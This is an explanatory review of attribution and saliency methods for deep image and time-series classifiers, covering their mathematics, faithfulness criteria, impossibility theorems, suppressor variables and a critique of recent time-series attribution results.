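# How well input-level attribution explains deep models of images and time series

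## What attribution maps compute and what they are asked to explain

Deep neural networks classify images, recordings and other measurements by passing thousands of input numbers through many layers of arithmetic to produce a score for each possible class. Nobody can read the reasons for a score off the network's weights, so researchers have developed methods that explain single predictions after training. The most common kind, attribution methods, give each element of the input (a pixel of an image, or a variable at one time step of a series) a number for its share in the output. Laid out in the shape of the input, these numbers form an attribution map, also called a saliency map or heatmap. Displays usually colour elements red if they raised the score and blue if they lowered it.

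People consult attribution maps when the reasons for a model's output matter. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a radiologist, who will probably trust a cancer diagnosis more if the map highlights tissue the radiologist had already identified as cancerous. Using a map this way assumes that it correctly shows what the network relied on. It also assumes that the evidence can be located at particular points in the input, which is not always true. For example, the pitch of a voice does not belong to any single moment of a recording.

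### Two classifiers and their maps

VGG-16, an image network that researchers often use as a test subject, takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels (50,176 pixels) and returns a score for each category of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) computes maps for photographs that VGG-16 classified correctly, including a lighthouse, a viaduct and a Greater Swiss mountain dog. The maps differ considerably by method. Occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time, produces a few coarse blobs. Integrated Gradients produces a fine speckle of red and blue in which practically every pixel has a score. Layer-wise relevance propagation keeps the fine detail but tends to mark whole features of the object, with less blue. The paper also compares the maps' average file sizes as a rough measure of how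 much a viewer has to take in. They were 698 bytes for occlusion, 1,828 for relevance propagation and 5,795 for Integrated Gradients.

In *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Classification of Audio Signals*, Becker, Ackermann and colleagues (2018) trained a time-series classifier to identify a speaker's gender from recordings of spoken digits. Its input is a raw waveform of 8,000 samples, covering one second of sound, and it is correct about 92% of the time. The attribution map gives each sample a score. For a recording of a man saying "zero", the scores vanish in the silence before and after the word, and within the word they fall mainly on the samples of large magnitude.

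Many series have several variables, such as a patient's hourly heart rate and blood pressure. The map is then a grid of time steps by variables. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) points out that gradient-based methods score each cell independently, and the resulting map does not link neighboring cells.

### How the methods arrive at their scores

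Let $f(x)$ be the score of the class in question for the input $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_d)$. The simplest attribution is the gradient, $\partial f / \partial x_i$, which is the rate at which the score changes for very small changes in $x_i$. Gradient times input multiplies this rate by the value of $x_i$, giving $x_i \cdot \partial f / \partial x_i$.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, show the difference on a model with two inputs. It predicts an investor's capital in ten years from two investments:

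$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2, \qquad x_1 = 100{,}000, \quad x_2 = 1{,}000.$$

The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the second investment comes out well ahead. That is the right ranking for someone deciding where to put the next dollar. Gradient times input gives 105,000 and 10,000, which is the right ranking for someone who wants to know where the 115,000 came from. (A misprint in the paper has 1,000 for the second share.)

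In a network with bends and flat stretches, the gradient can fail altogether. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, and so is gradient times input, although $x$ is the only thing that could have brought the output up to 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, compares the input with a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for "feature absent". It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

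$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the change in the output.

The investment model is easy to work through in the same way. Let the baseline be an investor with nothing, $x' = (0, 0)$. Because the model is linear, the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is 1.05 at every point of the line, so its average is 1.05 and the score is $100{,}000 \times 1.05 = 105{,}000$. The score of $x_2$ is $1{,}000 \times 10 = 10{,}000$. Together they make 115,000, which is the output minus the output at the baseline. This property goes by the name of completeness:

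$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x').$$

With the same model and input, changing the baseline to an investor who holds 1,000 in the second investment, $x' = (0, 1{,}000)$, leaves the score of $x_1$ at 105,000 but reduces the score of $x_2$ to zero. Completeness still holds because the output at the new baseline is 10,000, so the scores now have to sum to only 105,000.

For object recognition, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the baseline because it contains no object and gets a score near zero. With this baseline, a black pixel has $x_i - x'_i = 0$, so the formula gives it zero attribution however much the network relies on dark areas. Choosing a baseline is harder for time series because, as *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) observes, a stretch of heartbeat has no natural "off" state. Earlier methods use a flat line, noise or an artificial signal with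 a matching spectrum, and *GRAIL* argues that this choice often dominates the explanation.

Occlusion needs no gradients. It replaces one input, or one patch, with the baseline value and records the drop in the output, $f(x) - f(x_{\text{without } i})$. The map depends on the patch size. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, only the larger patches produced a map centred on the main subject of the photograph.

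Shapley values, which come from game theory, extend the same idea to every possible combination of inputs. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the inputs in the set $S$ are present. The score of input $i$ is the average change in output when $i$ joins the inputs already there, over all orders in which the inputs could arrive:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\ldots,d\} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

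These scores are also complete. Even a 100 by 100 pixel image has far too many orders to try, so practical methods such as SHAP estimate the values from a sample of combinations. They also need a rule for handling absent inputs. One rule fills them in from a baseline or reference data, and another averages over the values that are likely given the inputs still present. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) states that the two rules agree only if the inputs are statistically independent. Neighbouring pixels and successive heartbeat samples are not independent.

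Completeness does not determine what the scores should be. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the example $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0, because $x_1$ is the smaller input all along the straight line from the baseline. Shapley values give each input one half, because the output stays at zero until both inputs are present. Occlusion gives each input a score of 1, since removing either takes the output to zero, and the scores then add up to twice the output. Both Integrated Gradients and Shapley values satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one over the other "somewhat subjective", which seems right.

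Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards through the network. It starts with the output score and hands it down layer by layer, giving each unit a share in proportion to what that unit had contributed on the way up. If $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$ in the layer above, and $R_j$ is the relevance that has arrived at $j$, then

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j .$$

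The fractions for each $j$ add up to one, so the total relevance is the same in every layer: $\sum_i R_i = \sum_j R_j$. This is the conservation rule, which Samek and colleagues compare to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits. The rule holds only approximately when additive constants inside the network absorb some of the relevance. LRP has many variants. Ancona and colleagues proved that one of the basic ones is identical to gradient times input in networks whose only nonlinearity is the rectifier $\max(0, z)$.

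Grad-CAM weights the activations of an image network's last convolutional layer by the gradients of the class score. Each unit in that layer covers a sizeable region of the picture, and *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) describes the resulting map as coarse and specific to one class.

Attribution methods often disagree because they leave so many choices open. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and that a map means little unless the baseline and other choices used to produce it are reported.

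### Faithfulness, and two questions that are easy to confuse with it

An attribution map is faithful if it is correct about what the trained model computes, and plausible if people find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insisted on separating the two. They imagined a system that explains a text classifier by highlighting random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking explanations, distrust the silly ones and make better decisions as a result, even though the highlighting would not reflect how the classifier works. User approval, and even success in using a map, therefore don't measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubted that any explanation of a complex model could be perfectly faithful, and proposed treating faithfulness as a matter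 of degree.

The degree of faithfulness is hard to measure because reasonable measures can conflict. A map is faithful by one common measure if deleting its highest-scored inputs lowers the output, and by another if keeping only those inputs preserves the output. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, either of which is enough for the label "dog", and a map marks only one of them. Keeping only the marked dog preserves the score, so the map passes the second test. It fails the first because deleting the marked dog leaves the other in place. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) proved in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that these two measures and a third can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that each measure tests a different claim that one might read into the explanation, and that whoever picks a measure has to justify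 the claim.

A faithful map shows which inputs the model's function depends on, which may differ from the inputs that carry information about the target, the thing the model is meant to predict. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that is associated with blood pressure but not with age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a good model will use age to correct the reading. Age is then a suppressor, an input that carries no information about the disease by itself but helps to cancel noise in another input. If a map gives age a high score, a doctor would be wrong to conclude that age is a sign of the disease. Haufe and colleagues regard this as a failure of the methods, since people who consult the maps nearly always want to learn something about the data as well. One can accept their warning and still call the map faithful, because the model does depend on age.

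How much a person can understand from a map is also separate from whether the map is correct. The Integrated Gradients maps for VGG-16 could be correct at every pixel and still overwhelm a viewer.

### Three hard cases

The pitch of a voice is distributed across many samples of a recording, and a few samples aren't enough to identify it. Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, applied LRP to a network that classifies the speaker's sex from the raw waveform. Over time, the relevance was spread fairly evenly across the loud part of the recording and showed no visible strategy. They then converted the same scores into scores for frequencies, without changing the total. The relevance was now concentrated at a fundamental frequency between 180 and 200 Hz and at its multiples, which is typical of female voices. The map over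 time may therefore have been correct, but nobody could recognise the evidence when it was expressed as scores for points in time.

There is good evidence that a network can depend on pitch in this way. Becker and colleagues also trained a classifier on spectrograms, which show the strength of each frequency over time, and then stretched or squeezed the frequency axis to give male voices roughly the pitch of female voices and vice versa. Accuracy fell to about 20%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the network mostly named the opposite gender.

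An interaction is an effect of two or more inputs that is not the sum of their separate effects. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) uses a set of test images in which the class depends on an interaction. Every image shows two shapes built from small squares, and each shape is either brighter or darker than its surroundings. The image belongs to one class if both shapes are bright or both are dark, and to the other if they differ, so one shape alone gives no evidence of the class. A good attribution map will mark both shapes, but it would look much the same for a model that added up evidence from two unrelated places. The original Integrated Gradients paper, by Sundararajan and colleagues, acknowledges that the method ranks the importance of single inputs and leaves open how inputs work together and what reasoning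 the network follows.

The remaining case is a higher-level relationship, such as one peak following another. A cardiologist reads a heartbeat as a small P wave, then the sharp spike of the QRS complex, then the T wave. Suppose a classifier has to detect beats in which the second peak comes too late. An attribution map could reasonably give both peaks high scores whether or not the second is late, and it cannot score the delay itself, because the delay is not a sample. Similarly, *FreqRISE* (2024) notes that spoken digits probably differ in both the frequencies and the order of their sounds.

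These problems are worse for time series than for images, because a single time point means so little to a reader. Attribution methods rely on people understanding the inputs they score. Samek and colleagues give the example of a model of concrete strength, whose inputs, such as "cement" and "age", are easy to understand. A pixel means nothing alone, but viewers immediately recognise the ear or wheel on which a cluster of marked pixels lies. A reader told that sample 137 of a time series was important has nothing similar to recognise. Menadjiev and colleagues show a heartbeat in which two samples have exactly the same height but belong to different waves, so a cardiologist would read them quite differently. The problem is even worse for a pure tone, where no particular crest or trough matters more than the rest. Even so, a substantial part of the literature on explaining time-series models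 deals with what *C-SHAP for time series* (2025) calls point-based explanations.

Attribution maps for images have the same limitation. When a map gives high scores to a dog's flank, the network may be relying on the colour of the fur, its texture or the outline of the body. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, describes this limitation as the difference between "where" and "what": attribution maps locate the influential part of the image but don't show which of its properties had the influence.

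Researchers have proposed two alternatives to attribution maps. Interaction explanations score pairs or larger groups of inputs by how much their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Concept explanations score higher-level properties, such as stripes or an upward trend, which they usually represent as directions or components inside the network. The evidence on whether these do better than attribution maps comes from mathematical proofs, experiments with planted signals (features that experimenters add to the data so that they know where the relevant information is), removal tests on trained models, user studies and case reports.

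## Mathematical results on what one score per input can express

### Three models with the same scores

Suppose one model multiplies its two inputs, $x_1x_2$, and another averages them, $(x_1+x_2)/2$. Both models return 1 at the input (1, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0), so a complete attribution method gives scores that sum to 1 for each model.

Integrated Gradients needs the average derivative along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). For the product, the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which equals $\alpha$ at the point $(\alpha, \alpha)$:

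$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = (1-0)\int_0^1 \alpha \, d\alpha = \tfrac12 .$$

For the average model the derivative is 1/2 everywhere, so the score is again 1/2. The Shapley value of $x_1$ is also 1/2 in both models. In the product, adding $x_1$ first changes the output by 0 and adding it second changes it by 1, which averages to 1/2. In the average model, adding $x_1$ changes the output by 1/2 in either order. By symmetry $x_2$ gets the same scores, so both methods give both models the map (1/2, 1/2).

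Removing $x_1$ by setting it back to 0 lowers the product from 1 to 0 and the average from 1 to 1/2. A third model, $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$, also gets the map (1/2, 1/2) from both methods, but its output stays at 1 because either input alone is enough. If the inputs were two patches of a photograph, the map would look the same whether the network needed both patches, needed either one or added them up.

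Occlusion does distinguish the three models, giving each input a score of 1 in the first model, 1/2 in the second and 0 in the third. But the third model's output depends only on its two inputs, so it is strange that both score 0.

One might hope that some cleverer choice of scores would do better. You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, studied networks that predict by adding up one contribution $\alpha_i$ per input. They measured how far such a sum misses the true output $f$ when only the inputs in a set $S$ are present and the rest are zero:

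$$\Big| f(x_S) - f(0) - \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_i \Big| .$$

For the product at (1, 1), the errors for $x_1$ alone, $x_2$ alone and both together are $|\alpha_1|$, $|\alpha_2|$ and $|1 - \alpha_1 - \alpha_2|$, which add up to at least 1 whatever the scores are. A single score of 1 for the pair brings all three errors to zero. For the average model, scores of 1/2 and 1/2 bring all the errors to zero.

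You et al. proved a lower bound on the total error for sums of two products that share some inputs. They then computed such bounds numerically and found that they rise roughly exponentially with the number of inputs, $d$. This rise mostly reflects the number of subsets, because the total runs over all $2^d$ subsets of the inputs, and scores of zero would already keep the error on each subset to 2 or less. The more useful result is that a polynomial with $m$ terms needs at most $m$ group scores for zero error, provided the groups match the terms. A later section covers interaction scores, which also go beyond single inputs.

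### What a reader can infer from a score

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what someone who sees only the scores can conclude about the model. That person has to choose between two claims about how the output changes when one input moves by at most $\delta$. For example, a loan applicant may want to know whether a higher credit score would raise or lower the chance of approval. A hospital may want to know whether the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray affect the diagnosis.

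The reader can use any rule, including a randomised one, to decide from the scores whether to accept or reject the default claim. Bilodeau and colleagues evaluate the rule by its specificity, the probability of accepting the default claim when it is true, and its sensitivity, the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Each is taken at its lowest value across the models in the class. A reader who ignores the scores and guesses gets a specificity and a sensitivity that sum to 1, such as 0.5 each for a coin toss.

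The theorem covers methods with two properties. One is completeness. The other is linearity: if a model is a sum of functions of single inputs, each input gets the score that its own function would get alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. For any such method, and a sufficiently rich class of models,

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1,$$

so no rule for reading the scores is guaranteed to beat guessing.

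An example with one input shows why. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0. Model A is $f(x) = x$. Model B rises from 0 to 1.2 as $x$ goes from 0 to 0.8, then falls with slope $-1$, so it returns 1 at $x = 1$. Both models return 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline, so completeness gives both a score of 1. Yet raising $x$ slightly above 1 raises the output of A and lowers the output of B. Two models can also behave identically near the input and get different scores. If model A is changed only far from the input, so that it returns 5 at the baseline, its score becomes $-4$.

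Completeness ties the score to the model's output at the input and at the baseline, but doesn't constrain how the model behaves between them. Linearity extends the argument to many inputs, because a model that depends on only one of them gets the same score as a one-input model. A model class is "sufficiently rich" if it contains functions with an extra bend or two outside the neighbourhood in question. ReLU networks can represent any piecewise linear function, so they qualify once they are moderately large. The baseline must also lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood, as a black image normally does.

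Several things survive the theorem. Linear models are safe, since one slope describes them everywhere. Plain gradients are not complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that they answer the sensitivity question perfectly for small enough changes, where Integrated Gradients and SHAP can still fail. A reader can also skip the scores and query the model directly. If the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of input, then $n$ random queries within the neighbourhood detect an effect larger than $\varepsilon$ with sensitivity

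$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

and never raise a false alarm. With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five queries give 92% for a single pixel. For ten pixels taken together, Bilodeau and colleagues put the number at roughly 20,000 queries for over 90%. The cost grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so brute force suits a small watermark and is hopeless for a whole photograph.

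### Whether the worst case matters

One objection to the theorem is that it requires a rule to work for every model in the class, including model B, which looks contrived and might never result from training. Bilodeau and colleagues respond with an average-case result and experiments, but neither fully answers the objection.

The average-case result concerns models of the form $ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. With $n = 2$ and baseline inputs that average zero and have a mean square of 3/4, completeness makes the score $a/4 - 1$, while the slope of the model at the input is $2a - 1$. These have opposite signs when $a$ lies between 1/2 and 4, which is true of about 31% of the models. Bilodeau and colleagues state that the signs disagree 25% to 50% of the time for every baseline whose mean $n$th power lies between 1/2 and 1. That condition cannot be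 sufficient, because a single baseline at 0.9 with $n = 2$ meets it, yet the score is then $0.19a - 0.1$ and the signs disagree for only about 1% of the models. The result does hold when the baseline averages zero, which is common for tables of standardised data but unusual for images.

The experiments used ten trained networks for each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of small images (handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects). On 20 test examples, one input at a time was moved by up to 10% of its range to check whether the scores predicted how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and two related local methods, SmoothGrad and LIME, sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was close to guessing on the images.

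The image result is weaker evidence than it looks. Gradients failed too, so completeness can't be the whole explanation. The experiment also tests predictions about the effect of slightly changing one pixel, which few people use an attribution map to learn. A map could fail this test and still be right about which region of a picture matters. The theorem extends to groups of inputs, so in principle it applies to regions too, but the experiments did not test them.

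Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask how much one has to assume about a model for its explanations to carry information. They assume that the user knows the class of functions the model comes from and its prediction at one point. An explanation is informative if it further narrows down what the model could predict on other inputs. Gradients are uninformative on the class of all differentiable functions, because such a function can have any slope at a point and still take any value a short distance away. SHAP values are uninformative on the class of all decision trees. Both become informative if the class is simple enough, such as functions with small slopes and little curvature for gradients, and shallow trees for SHAP.

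This fits with the result that gradients work for tiny changes, since Günther and colleagues ask about predictions further away. It also makes the objection more precise, because anyone who believes that trained networks are well-behaved can specify how well-behaved and check whether that is enough. A limit on slope alone is not enough, at least for the readers that Bilodeau and colleagues consider, because their theorem still holds when every model in the class has a bounded slope. Günther and colleagues prove their results for tabular data and leave image classifiers to future work.

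### Rankings of correlated inputs

The models so far differed in what they compute. Correlated inputs cause trouble even among models that make practically the same predictions.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider rankings of inputs by overall importance, for instance mean absolute SHAP value across a dataset. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts input $j$ above input $k$ whenever $j$ is more important in that model. It is stable if retraining the model with a different random seed doesn't change it. It is complete if it orders every pair of inputs, which is different from the completeness of scores. They prove that no ranking has all three properties if some pair of inputs has opposite orders of importance in two trained models.

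The proof takes four lines. Suppose $j$ matters more in one model and $k$ in another. A complete ranking must place one above the other, say $j$ above $k$. A stable ranking is the same for both models, so it is unfaithful to the model in which $k$ matters more. The result is nearly true by definition, and the interesting part is how easily two models can disagree in this way.

Two neighbouring pixels in a patch of sky have almost equal brightness values, $a$ and $b$. A network that relies on $0.9a + 0.1b$ therefore makes almost the same predictions as one that relies on $0.1a + 0.9b$. The training data barely favour either network, so which one training produces depends on chance, through the random starting weights or the order of the examples. The same applies to successive samples of a heartbeat.

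Caraker and colleagues make this precise with a symmetry argument. If swapping two inputs leaves the data distribution unchanged, and the model class contains the swapped version of every model, then for any model that relies more on one input there is an equally accurate model that relies more on the other. Pixels satisfy these conditions only approximately, and a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so it cannot freely swap the weights of two pixels. For neural networks in general, Caraker and colleagues claim the result only on the condition that training makes one input of a correlated group dominant. But the theorem doesn't require symmetry. It requires only two trained networks that differ in which input of one pair they rely on more, and this is easy to meet when an image has tens of thousands of near-duplicate inputs.

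Their measurements come mainly from tabular data. In theory, the ranking of two interchangeable inputs flips between two trained models half the time, and they measured 48% on a breast cancer dataset. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed unstable rankings. They recommend averaging importance over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. On an image, this would give neighbouring pixels roughly equal importance, so the result would describe regions.

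Under the theorem, a map of a single prediction by a single network can still rank every pixel and be faithful to that network. But it would be a mistake to treat the fine detail of that ranking as a fact about the pictures that another, equally good network would share.

### Inputs that only cancel noise

Let a signal $s$ be either $-1$ or $1$, and let a model try to recover it from two measurements. One is the signal plus noise, $x_1 = s + n$. The other is the noise alone, $x_2 = n$. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, use this example, in which the best model is

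$$x_1 - x_2 = s + n - n = s .$$

It is always right. The input $x_2$ is a suppressor, and a model that saw only $x_2$ would have to guess.

Suppose $s = 1$ and $n = 3$, so the model receives $x_1 = 4$ and $x_2 = 3$ and returns 1. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give $x_1$ a score of 4 and $x_2$ a score of $-3$. The scores add up to 1, as both methods require. Someone who takes them as evidence about $s$ will think that $x_2$ counted strongly against the right answer.

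In a more general version, the noise in $x_1$ and the noise in $x_2$ are only partly correlated, with correlation $c$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. The best weight on $x_2$ is then $-c\,\sigma_1/\sigma_2$ times the weight on $x_1$. If $x_1$ is noisy enough, the uninformative input gets the larger weight in magnitude. Wilming and colleagues analyzed common methods in this setting and found that most give $x_2$ a non-zero score. Deleting $x_2$ also raises the model's squared error by $w_1^2c^2\sigma_1^2$, where $w_1$ is the weight on $x_1$, so a map scores better on a removal test if it marks $x_2$.

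Whether $x_2$ should get a score is disputed. Haufe and colleagues say it should not. They propose a minimum requirement called the statistical association property, under which a method may give an input a non-zero score only if that input is statistically associated with the target. They argue that the usual purposes of an explanation depend on this property. For example, a hiring model that gives weight to an applicant's sex may be using sex as evidence about job performance, or it may be subtracting the influence of sex from another input, which makes the decision less dependent on sex. An auditor who sees a high score cannot tell which. In photographs, lighting and weather can have the same role as $x_2$.

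One method that meets the requirement, the pattern approach, scores each input by its covariance with the model's output. In the example, the output is $s$, which has zero covariance with $n$, so $x_2$ gets a score of zero. Gjølbye and colleagues propose a method that extends this idea to single predictions of non-linear models.

The case for giving $x_2$ a score is that the model uses it; without it, the model returns $s + n$. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) defend this view in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* for readers who want to know about a particular model. They compare Shapley values under the two rules for absent inputs. Interventional Shapley values fill in absent inputs from reference data. For a linear model, they give each input its weight times its distance from the mean, so the scores in the suppressor example are again 4 and $-3$. Observational Shapley values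 fill in values that are likely given the inputs that are present, so the scores reflect correlations in the data.

Chen and colleagues found that interventional and observational attributions each did better in one experiment. On a model of loan defaults, they reset each applicant's highest-ranked inputs to the average one at a time, and the predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. For biological discovery, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the observational ranking recovered more of the 40. Observational attribution can also credit an input that the model never receives. When they trained a mortality model without body mass index, body mass index still received some credit because it correlates with waist circumference and other inputs.

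Haufe and colleagues concede that a developer who wants to drop unused inputs needs a list of everything the model uses, including $x_2$. The association requirement also has a serious weakness. As Martin and Haufe (2026) point out in *cc-Shapley*, it fails when only a combination of inputs carries information about the target. Let the target be the product of two fair coin flips, each coded as $-1$ or $1$. Either coin alone is independent of the product, so the requirement rules out a score for either coin, although together they determine the target. (Their printed example codes the coins as 0 and 1, in which case each coin alone does carry some information.) The same problem arises in the test images with two bright or dark shapes, where a strict association rule would produce an empty map.

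Their own proposal keeps the combinations and uses causal knowledge to remove suppressors. They illustrate it with a blood glucose test on a patient who ate breakfast despite instructions not to. Ordinary observational Shapley values make a large breakfast look like evidence against diabetes, because it offers another explanation for a high reading. The causal version gives breakfast no score. Computing it requires a diagram of what causes what, which is reasonable to ask for with glucose and breakfast but hard to imagine for an image of 50,176 pixels.

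A faithful map has to score $x_2$, just as it has to score age in the blood pressure example, but the critics are right that the score is easy to misread. In another dataset, $x_1$ and $x_2$ might be independent, each with its own information about the target, and the best model might still be $x_1 - x_2$. The scores at the input (4, 3) would again be 4 and $-3$. One therefore needs the data as well as the map to tell whether $x_2$ supplies evidence or cancels noise.

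### Inputs that never occur

Removing $x_2$ from the suppressor example means evaluating the model at (4, 0), an input that never occurs in the data because $x_1$ and $x_2$ always differ by exactly 1. Interventional Shapley values, occlusion and Integrated Gradients all depend on the model's behaviour at off-distribution inputs like this one, and researchers disagree about whether that behaviour should affect the scores.

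*Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) takes the strictest position. It defines a score as valid only if the data distribution supports it, and rules out any method that builds explanations from synthetic inputs, arguing that the model's behaviour on them is irrelevant. There is also a practical argument for excluding such inputs. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) examines models that rely on a protected attribute for every realistic input but switch to a harmless one for unrealistic inputs. SHAP and LIME query the unrealistic inputs and report the harmless attribute. Two metrics that grade explanations by perturbing inputs are misled in the same way.

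But two models that agree on all realistic inputs can still differ on others, which matters if a sensor breaks or the data shift. Methods that stay on the distribution also have to estimate which values are likely given the others, which is difficult for images. They also credit inputs that the model ignores, as with body mass index.

Staying on the distribution doesn't settle the question of suppressors either. Suppose the noise in the example is normal with a standard deviation of 3. Seeing only $x_1 = 4$, one would expect the model's output to be 0.42 on average. Seeing only $x_2 = 3$, one would expect 0. The observational Shapley values are therefore

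$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(0.42) + \tfrac12(1 - 0) = 0.71, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0) + \tfrac12(1 - 0.42) = 0.29 .$$

The suppressor keeps a score, and its sign has changed from negative to positive.

### A test with two time steps

Both disputes return in a recent paper on forecasting models. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that standard attribution methods confuse direct influence with influence that passes through a later time step. Its test case is a series with two observed values, $x_1$ and then $x_2$, from which a model forecasts the third. The series is autocorrelated, which means that earlier values help to predict later ones: $x_2 = \delta x_1 + \text{noise}$. Two models make the forecast:

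$$f_1 = \beta x_2, \qquad f_2 = \beta x_2 + \gamma x_1 .$$

Only $f_2$ uses $x_1$ directly. A third model appears in a version of the series without noise, where $x_2$ is exactly $\delta x_1$:

$$f_3 = \beta x_2 + \gamma (x_2 - \delta x_1) .$$

The bracket is zero for every series that can occur, so $f_3$ and $f_1$ always make the same forecast.

The paper draws a graph with an arrow from an input to the forecast if the forecast still depends statistically on that input once all the other inputs are known. It calls an explanation DAG-faithful (a DAG is a directed acyclic graph, a diagram of arrows without loops) if the arrows it implies encode the same dependencies. Two conditions follow. Models that agree on realistic inputs must get the same scores, and an input must get zero if the forecast is independent of it given the rest. By this standard, $x_1$ should get zero under $f_1$ and $f_3$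 and a non-zero score under $f_2$. The paper reports these scores for $x_1$:

| Method | $f_1$ (should be zero) | $f_2$ (should not be zero) | $f_3$ (should be zero) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients, Temporal Integrated Gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
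| FIT, WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

These numbers support the headline claim only weakly. KernelSHAP (a sampling approximation of SHAP), TimeSHAP (its adaptation to sequences) and all four gradient methods correctly separate $f_1$ from $f_2$ despite the autocorrelation. Of the methods in the table, only ShapTime clearly credits $x_1$ under $f_1$. A score of 0.01 counts as a failure for TS-MULE under $f_1$ but as a success for Dynamask under $f_2$.

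The paper also claims to prove that SHAP gives $x_1$ a non-zero score under $f_1$, whichever way it fills in absent inputs. This holds for observational Shapley values, which reflect the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$, but not for interventional ones, which give exactly zero to an input that the model's formula does not contain. KernelSHAP's score of 0.00 is consistent with the interventional result.

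In the remaining case, $f_3$, every SHAP-based and gradient method gives $x_1$ a score. Whether this is an error depends on how one settles the dispute about off-distribution inputs. The formula for $f_3$ contains $x_1$, so a faulty reading of $x_1$ would change the forecast of $f_3$ but not that of $f_1$. Someone who wants to know what the model computes should want the scores to show this dependence on $x_1$, while someone who cares only about series that can occur should not.

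FIT, WinIT and Dynamask stay closer to realistic inputs. FIT and WinIT replace a removed value with a sample from a learned model of plausible values, and Dynamask replaces it with a smoothed version of the series. All three avoid the false positive under $f_3$, but FIT and WinIT miss the direct influence of $x_1$ in $f_2$, and Dynamask barely detects it. The paper presents these three methods as the most promising starting point.

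Applied consistently to the noiseless series, the paper's criterion gives a score of zero to both inputs of $f_1 = \beta x_2$, even though the model simply multiplies $x_2$ by a constant. The paper removes the arrow from $x_1$ because $x_1$ adds nothing once $x_2$ is known. But $x_2$ equals $\delta x_1$, so $x_2$ also adds nothing once $x_1$ is known. The same definition therefore requires removing the arrow from $x_2$ and giving it a score of zero, but the paper still draws that arrow.

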